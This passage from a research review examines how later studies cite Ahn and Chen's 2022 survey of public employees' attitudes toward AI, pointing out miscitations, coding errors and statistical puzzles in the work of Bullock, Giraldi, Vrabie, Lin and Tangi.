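They can also say that the training in these studies was too general. *The Main Barrier to AI Adoption in the Public Sector* (2026) argues from two Brazilian cases that lack of training is the main thing keeping government from benefiting from AI, and that generic courses don't help. The method that worked, according to the paper, set out what the tool does, what the employee must do, and what the office requires before a document leaves the unit. Participants in North Carolina similarly complained that engineers and administrative staff needed separate sessions. But the Brazilian evidence compares productivity in one year with the year before, so it doesn't show that employees came to like AI more.

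Despite both replies, support for AI is not a good measure of whether training has worked. A good course at the Irish central bank might have made staff more eager to use AI on documents and more wary of using it on data, without changing their overall opinion. A course also cannot fix the tool itself. To do that, an agency needs to hear from the people who use it. Shorey points to Pennsylvania, where the governor's office and the union representing state benefits workers jointly announced an order in 2025. The order commits the state to drawing on employees' experience, and Shorey expects it to lead to a group that will evaluate AI from the workers' point of view.

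## How have other researchers used the study?

Researchers mostly cite Ahn and Chen's 2022 article to support the general point that employees' attitudes affect whether governments adopt AI. Some have built hypotheses on it or reused its survey questions, while others mention it only as background. A recurring mistake is to cite its finding about which beliefs are associated with support for AI as evidence of how many employees support it.

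### Evidence that employees' attitudes matter

Justin Bullock and four colleagues cite the study three times in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, which is about Americans' support for regulating AI. One of the four, Yi-Fan Wang, worked with Chen and Ahn on the 2023 survey about public values, so the team presumably knew the 2022 article well.

Their first citation is accurate. They write that public employees who see AI as positive and beneficial are more likely to support its adoption, which is close to what the abstract reports.

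In a passage about the worries AI raises, Bullock and colleagues also cite the study for the claim that public employees "may regard AI as their competitors rather than as their assistants". This is fair as a statement of what some employees might think, since Ahn and Chen did ask about it. But Bullock and colleagues then conclude that people have substantial concerns about AI, and how many employees expect AI to be a competitor matters for that conclusion. Ahn and Chen's abstract gives no number, and the link it reports could hold whether a tenth or two thirds of the respondents expected this.

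*Artificial Intelligence and Decision-Making in Government Functions*, a literature review in Swansea University's repository, cites the study for concerns about how negative perceptions affect the adoption of AI. This is reasonable but one-sided, and someone who knew the study only from this citation would think it was a warning about resistance. Ahn and Chen also looked at positive perceptions and found that familiarity with AI went with more support for it.

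The reviewers narrowed 2,870 papers down to 61, including Ahn and Chen's article (number 44), and coded each one for the benefits and challenges it reported. They credit the article with showing that AI reduces repetitive tasks and increases employee satisfaction, but neither claim is in the abstract. Ahn and Chen may discuss both in the article, though a survey of perceptions could show at most that employees expected these benefits.

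The review also cites studies 40 to 44 together for a long list of dangers, from income inequality to the loss of discretion, so readers can't tell which study supports which danger. One of those studies is about the construction industry and another is about chatbots. The coding has at least one clear error, a reference to study 65 in a list that ends at 61. Mistakes like these tend to spread because people use reviews partly so they don't have to read the original papers.

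### Hypotheses and survey questions

Bullock and colleagues cite Ahn and Chen a third time when setting up a hypothesis. They write that public employees' acceptance of generative AI depends on how safe and effective employees think it is. In the next sentence, they cite Ahn and Chen for the claim that bureaucrats may prefer to adopt AI if it benefits society. That is a fair paraphrase, but the two sentences together could give the impression that Ahn and Chen had evidence on generative AI. Their article came out before ChatGPT. Employees may well judge ChatGPT the same way as older systems, but this would need to be tested.

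Bullock and colleagues then predict that people who see more risk in AI will more strongly support slowing its development and banning its most advanced forms. Ahn and Chen's findings support this only loosely, because an employee can want AI in her own agency and also want strict laws about it. But a mid-2023 survey of 1,099 American adults supported the prediction. After controls for trust and demographic differences, each standard deviation increase in perceived risk was associated with 0.49 standard deviations more support for slowing AI down and 0.59 more for bans. This result doesn't depend on whether Bullock and colleagues read Ahn and Chen correctly.

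*Evaluating public sector employee perceptions towards artificial intelligence and generative artificial intelligence* (Giraldi, 2024) made more direct use of the study. It took Ahn and Chen's questions as a reference for a 17-question survey of 439 Italian public employees in the summer of 2023. The survey covered usefulness, worries about personal data, the future of generative AI, and willingness to support new technology at work. Its knowledge questions covered big data, machine learning, cloud computing and blockchain, much like the broad definition of AI that Ahn and Chen used in 2020. A respondent could therefore do quite well on them without knowing much about AI.

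The Italian respondents tended to see AI as an aid to their work rather than a replacement for them. The claim about competitors lacked this kind of evidence, and these responses count against it, at least in Italy. Giraldi also found, as Ahn and Chen had, that technical skills and earlier experience were associated with acceptance, although people who knew little about the technologies were still willing to use them.

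The survey also breaks down its results by job, which the 2022 abstract does not. Middle and senior managers were less willing than ordinary employees to support new technology, and health service staff were more willing than people in the armed forces. The result for managers conflicts with research cited by Bullock and colleagues, in which public managers were more willing than other staff to accept AI as an aid to decisions.

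There are reasons to be careful with the Italian results. Giraldi's statistical model accounts for 89.1 per cent of the differences in respondents' inclination towards generative AI, which is very high for a survey of attitudes. One predictor, willingness to support new technology, is so close to the outcome that the model may partly be predicting an attitude from itself. The article also describes the sample as mostly female but reports 196 women and 243 men.

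The survey is not a strict replication either. It was conducted in a different country, with some different subject matter, and after ChatGPT's release, so a difference from the American results could have several causes.

### Background on AI in government

Some authors cite the study for points that many other articles could have supported. The Swansea review, for example, cites Ahn and Chen for the remark that new technology can make government more efficient and help citizens get what they want from it. Nothing in the review depends on this remark, but readers learn little from it about the study, which was about employees.

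Vrabie (2024), in *Smart-optimism. Uncovering the Resilience of Romanian City Halls in Online Service Delivery*, scored the websites of Romania's 103 municipalities on 23 indicators, such as whether residents could submit a petition online. In the literature review, Vrabie writes that Ahn and Chen found that government employees have a favourable attitude to technology and high expectations of it. Ahn and Chen's finding was about AI, however, rather than technology in general. Vrabie also presents a comparison between employees as a description of employees overall, but employees who are more supportive than their colleagues can still have doubts.

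A second paper has a more serious error. In *Improving municipal responsiveness through AI-powered image analysis in E-Government*, Vrabie (2025) trained software to sort photographs residents had sent to a Romanian municipality of things like potholes, dumped rubbish and badly parked cars. Vrabie says that Ahn and Chen highlight employees' positive perception of AI "particularly in tasks involving visual data", but the 2022 abstract doesn't mention visual data or compare one kind of task with another.

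Vrabie also cites the study in a sentence about the benefits of deep learning for social good, including in public infrastructure. The same sentence cites an article from the consultancy McKinsey that, going by its title, is about how tools like ChatGPT could change your business. Neither source seems to fit the sentence, so carelessness is a more likely explanation than an unusual reading of Ahn and Chen. The errors don't affect Vrabie's own result that the software classified 92.8 per cent of the test photographs correctly.

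### Does willingness lead to use?

Lin (2026) examined both willingness to use AI and actual use in *Three Cheers for AI?*, a doctoral dissertation at National Chengchi University in Taiwan. Lin lists Ahn and Chen's article among the references but worked from a more formal theory, the Unified Theory of Acceptance and Use of Technology. It explains intention and use by four factors: usefulness, ease of use, the views of people who matter to the employee, and the equipment and support available.

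Lin added attitudes to generative AI and trust in it, then tested the full model on a 2025 nationwide online survey of Taiwanese civil servants. Lin used structural equation modelling, which estimates several links at once, in this case from beliefs to intention and from intention to reported use.

The results were nearly the opposite of what the theory predicts. Civil servants with a stronger intention to use generative AI reported using it less, and the four standard factors were associated with weaker intention. Only trust was associated with stronger intention, as expected.

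It is hard to know what to make of this. If the scores for the intention questions were accidentally upside down, every link with intention would change sign, which would account for both surprises at once. But then trust would become the odd one out. Another possibility is overlap between the predictors. Someone who finds a chatbot useful will usually also like and trust it, and a model that tries to separate such similar answers can give some of them the wrong sign. Lin treats measurement problems as one of four "suspects" and tried other versions of the model, which didn't easily remove the pattern. (That is some evidence against overlap, but a reversed scale would survive any number of new models.)

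Lin's 12 interviews are easier to interpret. Officials described using generative AI occasionally, for particular tasks, and they stressed practical drawbacks such as having to check its facts. Lin concludes that stated intention captures broad approval of generative AI, while use depends on the task, the burden of checking and the rules of the organisation. An official who supports chatbots but spends the day entering figures in a fixed form would have little reason to use one.

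Lin also suggests that some respondents answered to show that they approved of AI rather than to report what they planned to do. This matters less for Ahn and Chen, since approval is much of what they wanted to measure, but it is a reason not to read their results as a forecast of who will use AI. Checking facts may also take more effort now than it did at the time of their survey, because generative systems can make things up.

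In the interviews, Lin also found that officials often expressed fears of replacement as worries about competitiveness or the misuse of AI. This complicates the choice between seeing AI as an assistant and seeing it as a competitor, because the competitor they had in mind may sometimes have been a colleague who was better at using AI.

### From employees to organisations

Tangi, Rodriguez Müller and Janssen (2025), in *AI-augmented government transformation*, focus on organisations rather than individual employees. They cite Ahn and Chen as an example of research on individuals and on the cultural challenges of AI. They also cite the advice to train employees, and report it accurately, except that they call a culture of innovation "essential" for success, which is a stronger claim than any in Ahn and Chen's abstract.

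The similar title isn't evidence of influence. Tangi and colleagues present their term as new and explain it as a variation on "digital government transformation", a phrase already common in their field. They chose "AI-augmented" to stress that AI extends what people can do, and they don't credit the wording to Ahn and Chen.

Their theory treats an organisation as two systems that shape each other. The technical system consists of its tasks and its IT, and the social system of its structure and culture. AI has properties that earlier software mostly lacked, and Tangi and colleagues argue that an administration has to change both systems to cope with them:

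| Property of AI | Technical changes | Social changes |
|---|---|---|
| Learns from large amounts of data | Staff label and clean data | New data roles, wider understanding of data |
| Makes predictions with some autonomy | Staff audit the output | New oversight, realistic expectations |
| Gets worse without upkeep | Staff retrain and correct it | Maintenance teams, patience with slow improvement |
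| Develops quickly | IT systems that can take new tools | Outside partners, more flexible purchasing |

The evidence comes from 14 interviews in ten European countries, mostly with managers of government IT and AI units. A manager in Portugal said staff had to train a chatbot every day for 18 to 24 months before it was good enough. The manager's unit had 30 people looking after 14 AI applications. It spent 65 per cent of its time on maintenance and improvement, the equivalent of about 20 full-time staff.

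Ahn and Chen's survey would have missed most of this. An employee who had spent a year and a half correcting a chatbot would count as familiar with AI, like any other user. The survey was also about support for AI, which can't make up for bad procedures. More enthusiastic caseworkers would not have helped the families in the Dutch child benefit scandal, in which the authorities falsely accused many citizens of fraud. Tangi and colleagues mention the scandal and complain that people who examine such cases often concentrate on improving the algorithm and neglect how the organisation uses it.

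The interviews have the opposite weakness, because Tangi and colleagues spoke to the people running the projects rather than to the employees. One manager said that people hear "AI" and think of robots taking their jobs, and that the organisation tries to explain that AI will support them, but the interviews can't show whether employees are convinced. Researchers could use a survey like Ahn and Chen's to find those who remained unconvinced and compare their views of AI with those of their colleagues. They could also reach far more people, whereas 14 interviews can't show how common any of these changes are.

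Tangi and colleagues acknowledge that they simplify by treating AI as one thing, much as Ahn and Chen do, and by assuming that AI changes the organisation and not the other way round. The second simplification leaves out the influence of staff attitudes, which interested Ahn and Chen. If caseworkers refuse to work with a fraud score, their agency may drop it or buy something else, which changes the AI that the organisation has to adapt to.
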